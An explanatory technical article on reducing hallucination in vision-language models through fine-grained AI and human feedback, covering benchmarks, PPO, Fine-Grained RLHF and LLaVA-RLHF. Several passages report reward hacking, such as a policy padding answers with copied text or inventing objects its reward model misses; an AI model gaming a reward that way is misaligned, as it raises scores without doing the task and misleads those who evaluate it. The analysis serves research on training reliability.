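# Fine-grained AI feedback for vision-language models: segment-level hallucination labels and dense rewards

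## Hallucination in vision-language models and the role of a reward

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. It can caption a photograph or answer a question about a chart. Such models also hallucinate, meaning they make statements the image does not support. Fine-grained AI feedback is one remedy. Other AI models check each segment of a response, usually a sentence or part of one, and label the hallucinations. Developers use these labels to train reward models, whose scores then guide further training of the vision-language model. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) labels each segment by type of hallucination and trains a separate reward model for each type.

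### How the models are built

Most open vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a language model and a connector between them. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes these parts in LLaVA, a simple open model used in many experiments in this field. The encoder, CLIP, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The connector, a linear layer, maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model, Vicuna, processes the mapped vectors together with the words of the prompt, then generates text in the ordinary way. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the image, the prompt and the tokens so far, picks one and repeats.

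*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the three usual steps of training. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text. They then align the two on images with captions, and finally fine-tune the result on instructions and questions about images. The last step can use far less data than the language model has had in text. Sun and colleagues point out that LLaVA had 150,000 dialogues about images, while Flan, a text-only instruction collection, had more than 100 million examples. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's dialogues from captions and object positions, without access to the images, so some of the training data was wrong about them.

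### Why language habits can override the image

A language model has strong expectations about which words go together, called language priors. Researchers suspected that these priors cause hallucination before the current models existed. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption that reads "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. A classifier given only the picture predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Among the captioning systems the paper compares, those that hallucinated more also made errors closer to the guesses of a language model working from text alone.

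Li and colleagues found a matching pattern in vision-language models. They used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs labelled for 80 kinds of object, which developers had used to build much of the models' training data. In the four models they analysed, roughly half of the objects hallucinated in an image were among the ten most frequent in the collection. In pictures with a dining table, more than half were among the ten objects that most often appear alongside dining tables.

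A more direct test is to remove the image and measure how much the output changes. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with LLaVA-1.5 in *NoLan*, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence between the model's output with the image and its language model's output without it was 1.20 on questions answered without hallucination, but only 0.46 on questions where the model hallucinated, so the image made less difference there. They also show a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, for which the larger LLaVA-1.5 produces "seven" with or without the image.

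Their other experiment is weaker than it looks. They report that when LLaVA-1.5 goes wrong, its image encoder alone can still tell with 83% accuracy whether the object is present, and they conclude that the language model is mainly at fault. But their published precision and recall imply that the same answer was correct in about 82% of those cases, so a detector that always gave that answer would have done nearly as well.

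It is also unclear where the priors enter the model. *FADE* (2026) locates them in the feed-forward modules of certain layers of the language model. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, place the problem earlier in the model, in image vectors that training has pulled too close to the text representations, so that a linguistic bias obscures visual detail. A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines the finding that models give confident, often correct answers to questions about images they never received. Training on a reward doesn't require settling these questions, because the reward depends only on the output.

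### Three types of hallucination

Jing and Du distinguish three types:

- An object existence hallucination mentions an object that is not in the image.
- An object attribute hallucination gets a property of an object wrong, such as its colour, shape or size.
- An object relation hallucination misdescribes how objects stand to one another, in space or in an action that involves two or more of them.

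Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a red couch next to a remote control, and nothing else of note. The model responds: "A cat is lying on a blue couch, with a remote control in its mouth, and there is also a television." (This sentence is adapted from a LLaVA caption that Jing and Du print.) Each of the three segments contains one error. The couch's color is an attribute hallucination, the remote control's position is a relation hallucination, and the television is an existence hallucination.

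The categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) counts what a person or animal is doing as an attribute, and its relation questions cover only whether two objects are in direct contact. A cat holding a remote control could therefore count as either an attribute or a relation. Relation scores from different papers may not measure the same thing.

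### How researchers count hallucinations

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR (caption hallucination assessment with image relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues. It compares the objects in a caption with the objects that MSCOCO's labels and human captions list for the image, and it comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{|\{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}\}|}{|\{\text{all sentences}\}|}$$

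A lower CHAIR score is better. The cat response mentions four objects (cat, couch, remote control, television), of which one is absent, so its CHAIR$_i$ is 0.25. The blue couch and the remote control in the mouth don't raise the score, because CHAIR checks only whether objects are present, and only for MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object. The score also depends heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues changed it from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR$_i$ rose from 14.8% to 30.2%, while its captions grew from about 36 words to 99.

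FaithScore reaches further. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, first have ChatGPT pick out the segments that describe the image, leaving aside those that interpret or add background knowledge. ChatGPT then breaks these segments into atomic facts, the smallest statements that one can check by themselves. A verifier, which is a model that takes an image and a statement, judges whether the image supports each fact. With equal weights, as the method uses in practice, the score is

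$$\text{FaithScore}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s(e_j,I)$$

where $N$ is the number of atomic facts and $s(e_j,I)$ is 1 if the verifier finds that image $I$ supports fact $e_j$, and 0 otherwise. One could split the cat response into seven facts: there is a cat, there is a couch, the couch is blue, the cat lies on the couch, there is a remote control, the remote control is in the cat's mouth, there is a television. Four hold, which gives 0.57. A sentence-level version takes the share of descriptive segments free of any hallucination, and here that share is zero.

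FaithScore inherits the errors of the models that compute it. ChatGPT's labels for which segments were descriptive matched those of human annotators about 91% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5, the best verifier in the comparison, classified about 85% of the facts correctly. FGAIF produces its training labels by nearly the same steps, so FaithScore is not a fully independent test of FGAIF.

CHAIR and FaithScore measure precision, the share of what a response mentions that is right, but not recall, the share of what is in the image that the response mentions. If the model had answered "There is a cat", it would have had a perfect score on both. Rohrbach and colleagues accepted this limitation, reasoning that a caption is a summary and that people tend to mind a false object more than a missing one. The limitation is more serious when training a model, because saying less is an easy way to make fewer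 mistakes. In Jing and Du's comparison, InstructBLIP, a model that gives short answers, had the best CHAIR and FaithScore results, and they suggest brevity as the likely reason.

AMBER is the benchmark here that does count omissions. Wang and colleagues chose 1,004 images that they expected to be absent from the models' training data, and annotated all visible objects, including carpets and floors. On the prompt "Describe this image." they compute four numbers. One is CHAIR, with their own object list. Cover is the share of annotated objects that the response mentions:

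$$\text{Cover}=\frac{|\{\text{annotated objects mentioned}\}|}{|\{\text{annotated objects}\}|}$$

Hal is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object, and Cog is the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of absent things people would readily imagine in the scene. Both should be read alongside Cover. In the 2023 results, GPT-4V hallucinated in 30.7% of its responses and Qwen-VL in only 23.6%, but GPT-4V mentioned 67.1% of the objects and Qwen-VL 49.4%. AMBER also has yes/no questions on existence, attributes and relations. Its combined AMBER Score averages the F1 on those questions with one minus CHAIR and leaves out Cover, so it doesn't measure how many of the objects a model mentions.

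MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions of eight types, and GPT-4 grades the answers. This grading suits free text better than object lists do, but it makes the result depend on a model's judgement. With only 96 questions, one changed verdict moves the hallucination rate by about a percentage point, and each question type has only 12 questions on average. Sun and colleagues also selected the questions adversarially against the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which partly explains that model's low scores and makes improvements over it look larger than they would on questions chosen without regard to its performance.

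Li and colleagues designed POPE (polling-based object probing evaluation) to avoid CHAIR's sensitivity to prompts. It uses only questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version takes 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each, three about present objects and three about absent ones. The absent objects are random, popular (the most frequent in the collection) or adversarial (those that most often accompany what is in the picture). The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right and recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes". An F1 in the sixties means little, since MultiModal-GPT reached 66.7% by saying "yes" to practically everything, with an accuracy of 50%. POPE doesn't test attributes or relations, and Sun and colleagues found that a model's yes/no answers are sometimes inconsistent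 with its own detailed descriptions.

POPE's labels are faulty too. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, re-annotated the images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. For models that already do well, faulty labels can account for more of the counted errors than the models' own mistakes do. *SpecLook* (2026), which tests a method for models that inspect images in steps, lists 234 answers on POPE that the original labels mark as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these are right, 41 are dropped as ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong.

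The corrected benchmark gives one of the better recent estimates of how common hallucination is. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open-weight models. Averaged over the three variants, the models wrongly answered "yes" to between 3% and 21% of the questions about absent objects. The models at the two ends of that range differ in how readily they answer "yes" as much as in how well they recognise objects. PaliGemma2-3B, at 3%, missed about one in ten of the objects that were present, while InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, at 21%, missed almost none. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the figures don't carry over to the frontier systems of 2026. The figures also cover only single yes/no questions, and a long description offers many more chances for error. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, still call hallucination a persistent challenge.

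### Reinforcement learning from feedback

Training on example answers teaches a model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers instead, and it has three steps.

First, the model generates responses to a set of images and prompts, and a judge evaluates them. The judge is a person in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and another model when the feedback comes from AI. Often the judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

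Second, developers train a reward model on these judgements. In Sun and colleagues' version it has the same architecture as the vision-language model, except that it outputs a single number for the whole response. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, with image $I$ and prompt $x$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(I,x,y^+)-r(I,x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's.

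Third, the vision-language model, now called the policy, generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This step optimizes the score, which can rise even when hallucination gets worse. Rohrbach and colleagues found this in 2018 with a captioning system called TopDown. Reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, raised the system's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. When a policy raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure, it is called reward hacking.

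The usual algorithm for the third step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. It treats each token as an action. The state $s_t$ consists of the image, the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$. The policy gives $y_t$ probability $\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)$, and $r_t$ is the reward received at that token. One round of training runs as follows.

The algorithm first subtracts a KL penalty from the reward:

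$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty lowers the reward for tokens to which the policy assigns a higher probability than $\pi_{\text{init}}$ does. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the penalty equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models. It is included because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling its training data, and a policy that drifts far from $\pi_{\text{init}}$ may produce strange outputs that score highly.

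A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward is still to come:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,\tilde r_k\;\middle|\;s_t\right]$$

This is the average total reward from this point to the last token $T$, taken over responses with this beginning. The discount $\gamma$ is 1 or just below it, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count slightly less. The network learns by comparing its estimates with the rewards that followed. Sun and colleagues initialise it from the reward model.

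From rewards and values, generalised advantage estimation computes how much better each token turned out than expected:

$$\delta_t=\tilde r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The surprise at a token, $\delta_t$, is the token's reward plus the change in expected future reward. The advantage $\hat A_t$ adds up the surprises from that token onward, giving less weight to more distant ones. With $\lambda=0$, only the immediate surprise counts, so the estimate is only as good as the value function. With $\lambda=1$, all later surprises count in full, so the estimate relies less on the value function but includes the noise of all later tokens.

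The policy then changes so as to raise PPO's clipped objective:

$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the response. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the clipped objective stops improving once the ratio rises above 1.2 in the first case or falls below 0.8 in the second. Clipping restrains the change in each round of updates, whereas the KL penalty restrains how far the model moves from its starting point over all of training.

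### What a single score leaves out

With a reward model that scores whole responses, $r_t$ is zero at every token except the last. This is a sparse reward. Leave the KL penalty aside and set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. The value terms inside the sum then cancel, and the advantage shrinks to

$$\hat A_t=r_T-V(s_t)$$

which is the final score minus what one expected at that point. Say the cat response gets a score of −1 and the value function predicted −0.2 throughout. Every token then has an advantage of −0.8. The correct "cat" becomes less probable by the same rule as the false "blue", and nothing in the signal singles out the television.

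A smaller $\lambda$ alone does not fix this. At $\lambda=0.95$, the final score has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end. Nearly all of the learning signal for early tokens has to come through the value function.

That network could in principle identify the wrong word. If it had learned that responses with "blue" at this point tend to score low, its estimate would drop there, and the surprise $\delta_t$ would appear at that word. But it learns only from whole-response scores, so it needs many responses to infer which words go with low scores. Sparse rewards do work in practice, but less efficiently, and the difficulty grows with the length of the response. A dense reward gives several scores within one response, which directly provides some of the information about which words go with low scores.

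Preference labels also omit the kind of error. If one response invents a television and the other gives the couch the wrong colour, the label records which response the judge preferred, but not why. Sun and colleagues asked annotators about hallucination and helpfulness separately, but trained one reward model on both, so a low score may mean a false object, a wrong colour or an unhelpful answer.

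## Fine-Grained RLHF: a reward for every segment of a text

Researchers first tried separate rewards for separate segments and kinds of error on text alone. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) presented this method, Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), at NeurIPS in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. People marked the errors by hand, and FGAIF later used AI models for this.

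Fine-Grained RLHF changes ordinary RLHF in two ways. The policy gets a reward at the end of every segment instead of a single one at the end of the response, and each kind of error has its own reward model, so an irrelevant sentence and a false one lower different scores. The policy receives the weighted sum of these scores, minus the usual KL penalty. The rest of PPO is unchanged.

### Detoxification: the same score, given sooner

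The simpler of the two experiments tested only the timing of the reward. The policy was GPT-2 large, an older language model with about 770 million parameters, which continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 prompts from the web that easily lead GPT-2 to write offensive text. The reward came from Google's Perspective API, a classifier trained on human judgements to rate the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1.

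For the sparse reward, Wu and colleagues rated the finished response $y$ and used $1-P(y)$, where $P$ is the toxicity rating. For the dense reward, they rated the text again after each sentence $y_j$ and used the change:

$$R_j=P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Suppose the toxicity rating is 0 at the start, then 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 after three sentences. The rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and 0, so the middle sentence gets most of the penalty. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate ratings cancel, leaving a constant minus the toxicity of the whole response. The per-sentence reward and the whole-response reward therefore rank finished responses in the same order. They differ in whether the policy learns where the toxicity came in, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of reward density.

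The toxicity score was the highest toxicity rating among four continuations sampled for each test prompt, averaged over prompts. The fluency measure was perplexity under GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Perplexity is low when that model gives the text a high probability.

| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Sparse reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Dense reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

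The dense reward cut toxicity by 0.111, about 1.8 times as much as the sparse one, with almost no loss of fluency. GeDi and DExperts, two methods that steer word choice during generation, had toxicity scores of 0.154 and 0.136, with perplexities above 22. None of these methods changed the variety of wording much.

With the dense reward, toxicity on held-out prompts also dropped much sooner in training, while perplexity stayed low. Wu and colleagues show this in training curves but don't quantify the speed-up. Part of it may come from the KL weight, which was 0.1 in the dense run and 0.3 in the sparse run. They chose these values to bring the two runs to similar perplexity, but they also found that a heavier penalty leaves more toxicity. Still, the dense run also produced more fluent text, so it did not simply sacrifice fluency to lower toxicity. A larger concern is that Perspective scores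 were used both as the reward and to evaluate the results. Responses were also at most 48 tokens long, so the dense reward consisted of a few scores per response.

In both experiments, the hyperparameter search selected $\lambda=0.99$ for the single reward and $\lambda=0.95$ for the dense one. The lower value does less harm with dense rewards because early tokens have rewards close after them, not just a score at the end of the text.

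### Marking errors in long answers

The question-answering experiment tests both changes together. Wu and colleagues built a dataset called QA-Feedback from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions with human-written answers of about 65 words. The model has to answer each question from several Wikipedia passages supplied with it. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

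The starting policy was T5-large, again with about 770 million parameters, fine-tuned on human answers to 1,000 of the training questions. It then answered the remaining training questions and the development questions, and paid crowd workers marked the errors in one response to each question.

Workers highlighted each faulty stretch of text, as short as possible, and gave it one of five labels: irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages, or unverifiable from them. The researchers merged the first three into one error type, relevance, and the last two into another, factuality. Factuality errors are hallucinations, judged against passages instead of an image. Workers also marked passage sentences whose content the response should have included, and these omissions form a third error type, missing information. Finally, they rewrote the response to fix everything they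 had marked.

Workers who marked a stretch of text as irrelevant did not check whether it was true, which partly explains why 76% of the marked stretches were relevance errors and only 24% were factual errors. Three quarters of the responses lacked some information.

Fine-Grained RLHF bases its segment lengths on how well annotators agreed. On 300 examples with two annotators each, the annotators rarely marked exactly the same spans. But they agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained a relevance error in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%. The relevance reward therefore applies to sub-sentences, which end at a comma or semicolon, and the factuality reward to sentences. The completeness reward covers the whole response because missing information can't be located in the text. Agreement on completeness was 85%, though two people who each labeled three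 quarters of the responses incomplete at random would already agree 62.5% of the time.

When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the starting model answered that Robert Borden held the office from 1911 to 1920, and then that Arthur Meighen held it "from 1920 to 1926". But Meighen lost office in 1921 and returned for only a few months in 1926. A single score for the whole answer would lower the probability of both sentences. A correct factuality reward is +1 for the sentence on Borden and −1 for the one on Meighen.

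### The reward models and their accuracy

All the reward models start from Longformer-base, a small text encoder that can take long inputs. The relevance and factuality models classify each segment as having an error or not, and the reward is −1 for an error and +1 otherwise. The relevance model's input is only the question and the response, while the factuality model's input also includes the passages.

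The completeness model gives each response a single score and learns from pairs of responses, with the same loss as an ordinary preference model. The researchers ranked these pairs automatically. They sampled four responses to each question, matched each one to the passage sentences it drew on, and preferred responses whose sentences overlapped more with the ones used in the worker's corrected version.

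For the baseline, the same workers saw four responses per question and said which of each pair was better overall. These judgements trained a single preference model.

| Reward model | Segment | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | sub-sentence | 7,379 with an error, 8,059 without | 69.6% |
| Factuality | sentence | 1,600 with an error, 3,411 without | 77.8% |
| Completeness | whole response | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% |
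| Overall preference | whole response | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% |

None of these models is very accurate. About 68% of the factuality model's training sentences had no error, so on similar data a model that always answered "no error" would score only ten points lower. The factuality model often misjudged sentences that paraphrased the passages instead of copying them. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all involved background information, whose relevance is hard to judge.

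The preference model was right only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports using specific labels, since people evidently find it hard to weigh several kinds of fault when comparing two long texts. It also makes the baseline weak. The experiment doesn't test the three reward models with scores given only at the end of the text, so it doesn't show how much of any gain comes from dense rewards and how much from better reward models.

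A more accurate reward model may not always produce a better policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5 policies on the same data with reward models of varying accuracy, and the moderately accurate ones produced the best policies. However, other reward models, not people, judged the results. These judges had the same accuracy figures as the reward models in the table, so they were wrong in 22 to 30% of cases.

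### Results on question answering

Wu and colleagues had the same group of workers mark errors in responses to 200 test questions. Training on the single preference reward greatly reduced factual errors compared with the starting model, but increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Fine-Grained RLHF made fewer errors of every type than either of these models. Its responses were more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest.

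The automatic scores on all 948 test questions agree. They are the shares of segments that the relevance and factuality models classify as error-free.

| Policy | Relevance | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 |
| Preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 |

The fine-grained policy was trained with these reward models, so the human evaluation is better evidence than their scores. The relevance score is still interesting because it didn't improve. Giving relevance its own reward only prevented the decline that came with the preference reward.

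The advantage nearly disappeared when the workers compared whole responses. They preferred Fine-Grained RLHF on 61 questions (30.5%) and the preference-trained policy on 49 (24.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce. Fine-Grained RLHF reduced the errors it targeted, but it is much less clear that people liked its responses better overall.

The researchers also fine-tuned T5-large on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. Fine-Grained RLHF was more factual than this model too, and somewhat more complete (22% of cases against 17%), although it used only 1,000 written answers.

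### How the weights shape behaviour

The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Wu and colleagues then changed only the relevance weight:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

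Changing one weight by 0.1 changed every measure, including length. An example suggests why. Suppose the policy adds a sentence of background copied from a passage, and the reward models judge it true but irrelevant. The factuality reward adds 0.5. If the sentence has two sub-sentences, a relevance weight of 0.2 subtracts 0.4, leaving a net reward of 0.1. A weight of 0.3 subtracts 0.6, leaving a net penalty of 0.1. The weights alone are therefore a poor guide to how much each quality counts, because a reward for every sub-sentence is applied far more often than one for the whole response.

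The longest responses were also the most factual because the policy could copy from the passages, and copied sentences are nearly always true to them. Padding responses with copied text raised the factuality score. This result should not carry over to image description, where the policy has no such text to copy and longer responses usually contain more hallucinations.

The rewards also conflicted during training. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward did the reverse. The factuality reward rose throughout, and the three eventually reached a balance.

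Removing one reward model at a time shows which behavior each one limits. On the development set, the average response length rose from 102 tokens with all three rewards to 179 without the relevance reward, close to the limit of 200, as the policy copied large parts of the passages. The completeness score nearly tripled, from 0.266 to 0.742, but the responses became less like the human-written ones, a mild case of reward hacking.

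Without the factuality reward, responses became short and direct, and only 64% of their sentences were judged factual, compared with 73.5% for the starting model. One question asked how much it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012. The passages give about $2 billion for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The policy trained without the factuality reward gave that figure as the cost of raising the ship, while the policy trained with all three rewards correctly gave it as the total cost of the disaster. Dropping the completeness reward did less damage, but responses were a little shorter and left out relevant information.

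Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALaRM*, object to using a plain weighted sum of rewards throughout training because, they argue, the policy's training signal doesn't show which reward a change came from. They reused the QA-Feedback data, the starting policy and the three reward models, and scored whole responses with an existing general reward model. Their method adds the factuality reward only when the whole-response score is in roughly the top 30%. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the result to a plain weighted sum in 54% of decided comparisons, but the figure varied by about six points over three runs. Training on factuality alone did as well by the same judge, so this is weak evidence against weighted sums. The experiment does confirm the effect on length, since factuality alone produced the longest responses, averaging 117 tokens against 88 for the whole-response score alone.

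### Cost and limits

Marking errors took a worker about six minutes per question, the same as comparing the four responses for the preference baseline. In that time, the worker produced either detailed labels on one response or six rough comparisons. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per question on average, or $16.50 an hour, which comes to roughly $5,500 for the 3,353 questions with marked errors.

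The Fine-Grained RLHF paper describes three limits. Dense rewards need more computation because the reward models have to score every segment. This added only about 1% to training time in the question-answering experiment, but detoxification required a separate call to Perspective for each sentence. For every new task, someone also has to decide which errors to count and how long the segments should be. Finally, the labels were unusually clean because the researchers picked 15 workers from about 70 who took a qualification test and kept checking their work. Ordinary users of a released model would give much noisier feedback.

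They also left open whether a model such as GPT-4 could supply the labels instead of people.

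## LLaVA-RLHF: one human-trained score for the whole response

In September 2023, Sun and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to LLaVA. They describe the result, LLaVA-RLHF, as the first vision-language model trained this way. It comes in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its reward model gives one score for a whole response. The reward model also receives human-written captions of the image, which the policy does not. Jing and Du later used LLaVA-RLHF as their main baseline for FGAIF, which has the same base model and reward model architecture.

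### Supervised tuning first

Sun and colleagues first improved LLaVA's training data. They set aside 60,000 of its GPT-4-written dialogues for later stages and fine-tuned on the remaining 98,000 and on human-annotated data: 83,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k. They call the resulting model LLaVA-SFT+. It is the right baseline for the later stages, because the original LLaVA lacks both the new data and the reinforcement learning.

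The LLaVA-RLHF paper also gives another reason for training on more than example answers. The person writing an example doesn't know what the model can detect in the image, so imitating examples can teach the model to guess. A reward can instead favour admitting uncertainty. One of the paper's test questions asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle in the image is parked and has no rider. LLaVA answers that the rider is a woman, and LLaVA-SFT+ answers that the rider is a man. LLaVA-RLHF answers that the image shows only a parked motorcycle and doesn't provide enough information, although it then discusses "the rider" anyway.

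### Ten thousand comparisons

For the preference data, LLaVA-SFT+ generated new versions of the last response in 10,000 of the reserved dialogues. Crowd workers then compared two responses at a time and chose the one with fewer hallucinations. If the two tied, they chose the more helpful or less incorrect one. The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each, while Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per question to have errors in text marked.

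A label that compares two responses doesn't identify the individual errors in either one. In an example from the workers' instructions, two responses describe a picture of a busy street. The first mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles that are not there, and the second mentions a man holding an umbrella, though nobody in the picture is holding one. The correct label is that the second response has fewer hallucinations. The reward model therefore learns to give the second response a higher score, even though it includes the false umbrella.

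The reward model for both versions of LLaVA-RLHF starts from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-SFT+.

### Captions for the reward model

In preliminary experiments, this reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model it starts from, which connects images and text poorly. A policy could then invent objects without lowering its score, a case of reward hacking. The usual remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons of the policy's latest responses, but this is expensive, and Sun and colleagues doubted that more comparisons would make the reward model much better at judging images.

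Factually Augmented RLHF gives the reward model more information. For MSCOCO photographs, the reward model's input includes five human-written captions. For A-OKVQA questions, it includes three rationales, which are short explanations of the correct answer. The 10,000 preference labels stay the same, and the reward model receives the extra text both when it trains on them and when it scores the policy. If a caption mentions a red couch, the reward model can find the error in "blue couch" by comparing the two texts. The policy still works from the image without this text, so the finished model needs no captions.

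### Rules for correctness and length

Sun and colleagues then added terms that follow fixed rules. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the reward for a response $y$ to prompt $x$ about image $I$, with reference text $c$, is

$$R=r_\theta(I,c,x,y)+2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]+k\,\frac{|y|}{896}-8\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{incomplete}]$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $|y|$ is the length in tokens, and 896 is the maximum length. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The correctness term applies only to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, where the data contains the right answer.

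LLaVA-RLHF includes the length term because models trained with human feedback tend to become wordy, and in vision-language models extra words tend to bring extra hallucinations. Its coefficient $k$ is −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning. A 200-token response loses about 2.2 points on a general question and 8.9 on a detailed description, but gains 0.6 on a reasoning question. In a detailed description, the term penalizes a true sentence as much as a false one of the same length, so only the reward model's score can favor the true one.

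Reinforcement learning used 72,000 prompts: 50,000 from the reserved LLaVA dialogues, 12,000 from A-OKVQA and 10,000 from VQA-v2. The researchers kept only the first question from each dialogue, because later ones follow GPT-4 answers that may contain hallucinations. PPO made four passes over the prompts in about 500 steps, with a KL weight of 0.1. Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ were 1, as in the earlier example of a sparse reward.

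### What reinforcement learning changed

Besides POPE and MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues used two general tests. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates the model's answers to 90 questions, and the score is that rating as a percentage of the one GPT-4 gives to a text-only GPT-4's answers. MMBench has 2,974 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | POPE F1 | MMBench |
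|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 81.0 | 1.55 | 76% | 76.0 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 86.3 | 1.76 | 67% | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 94.1 | 2.05 | 68% | 81.5 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA 13B | 84.9 | 1.11 | 84% | 77.1 | 47.5 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 85.2 | 2.43 | 55% | 82.8 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 95.6 | 2.53 | 57% | 81.9 | 60.1 |

Adding the supervised data lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench. Reinforcement learning then raised the score but left the rate unchanged. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, giving 0 to 2 if it contains a hallucination and 3 to 6 if it doesn't. Within each range, more informative answers get higher grades. Since the hallucination rate didn't change, the gain must come from more informative answers. Sun and colleagues also report a 60% improvement on this benchmark over other baselines, but the 13B version of InstructBLIP scored 2.14, and LLaVA-RLHF's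 best result is only 18% above that.

POPE gives better evidence of an effect on hallucination, even though F1 fell slightly. Half of its questions are about absent objects, so both error rates can be calculated from the published accuracies and shares of "yes" answers. Averaged over the three variants, the 7B model wrongly answered "yes" to about 9% of questions about absent objects, down from about 14%, but it missed about 25% of the objects that were present, up from 20%. It answered "yes" less often, which prevented some hallucinations but caused more omissions.

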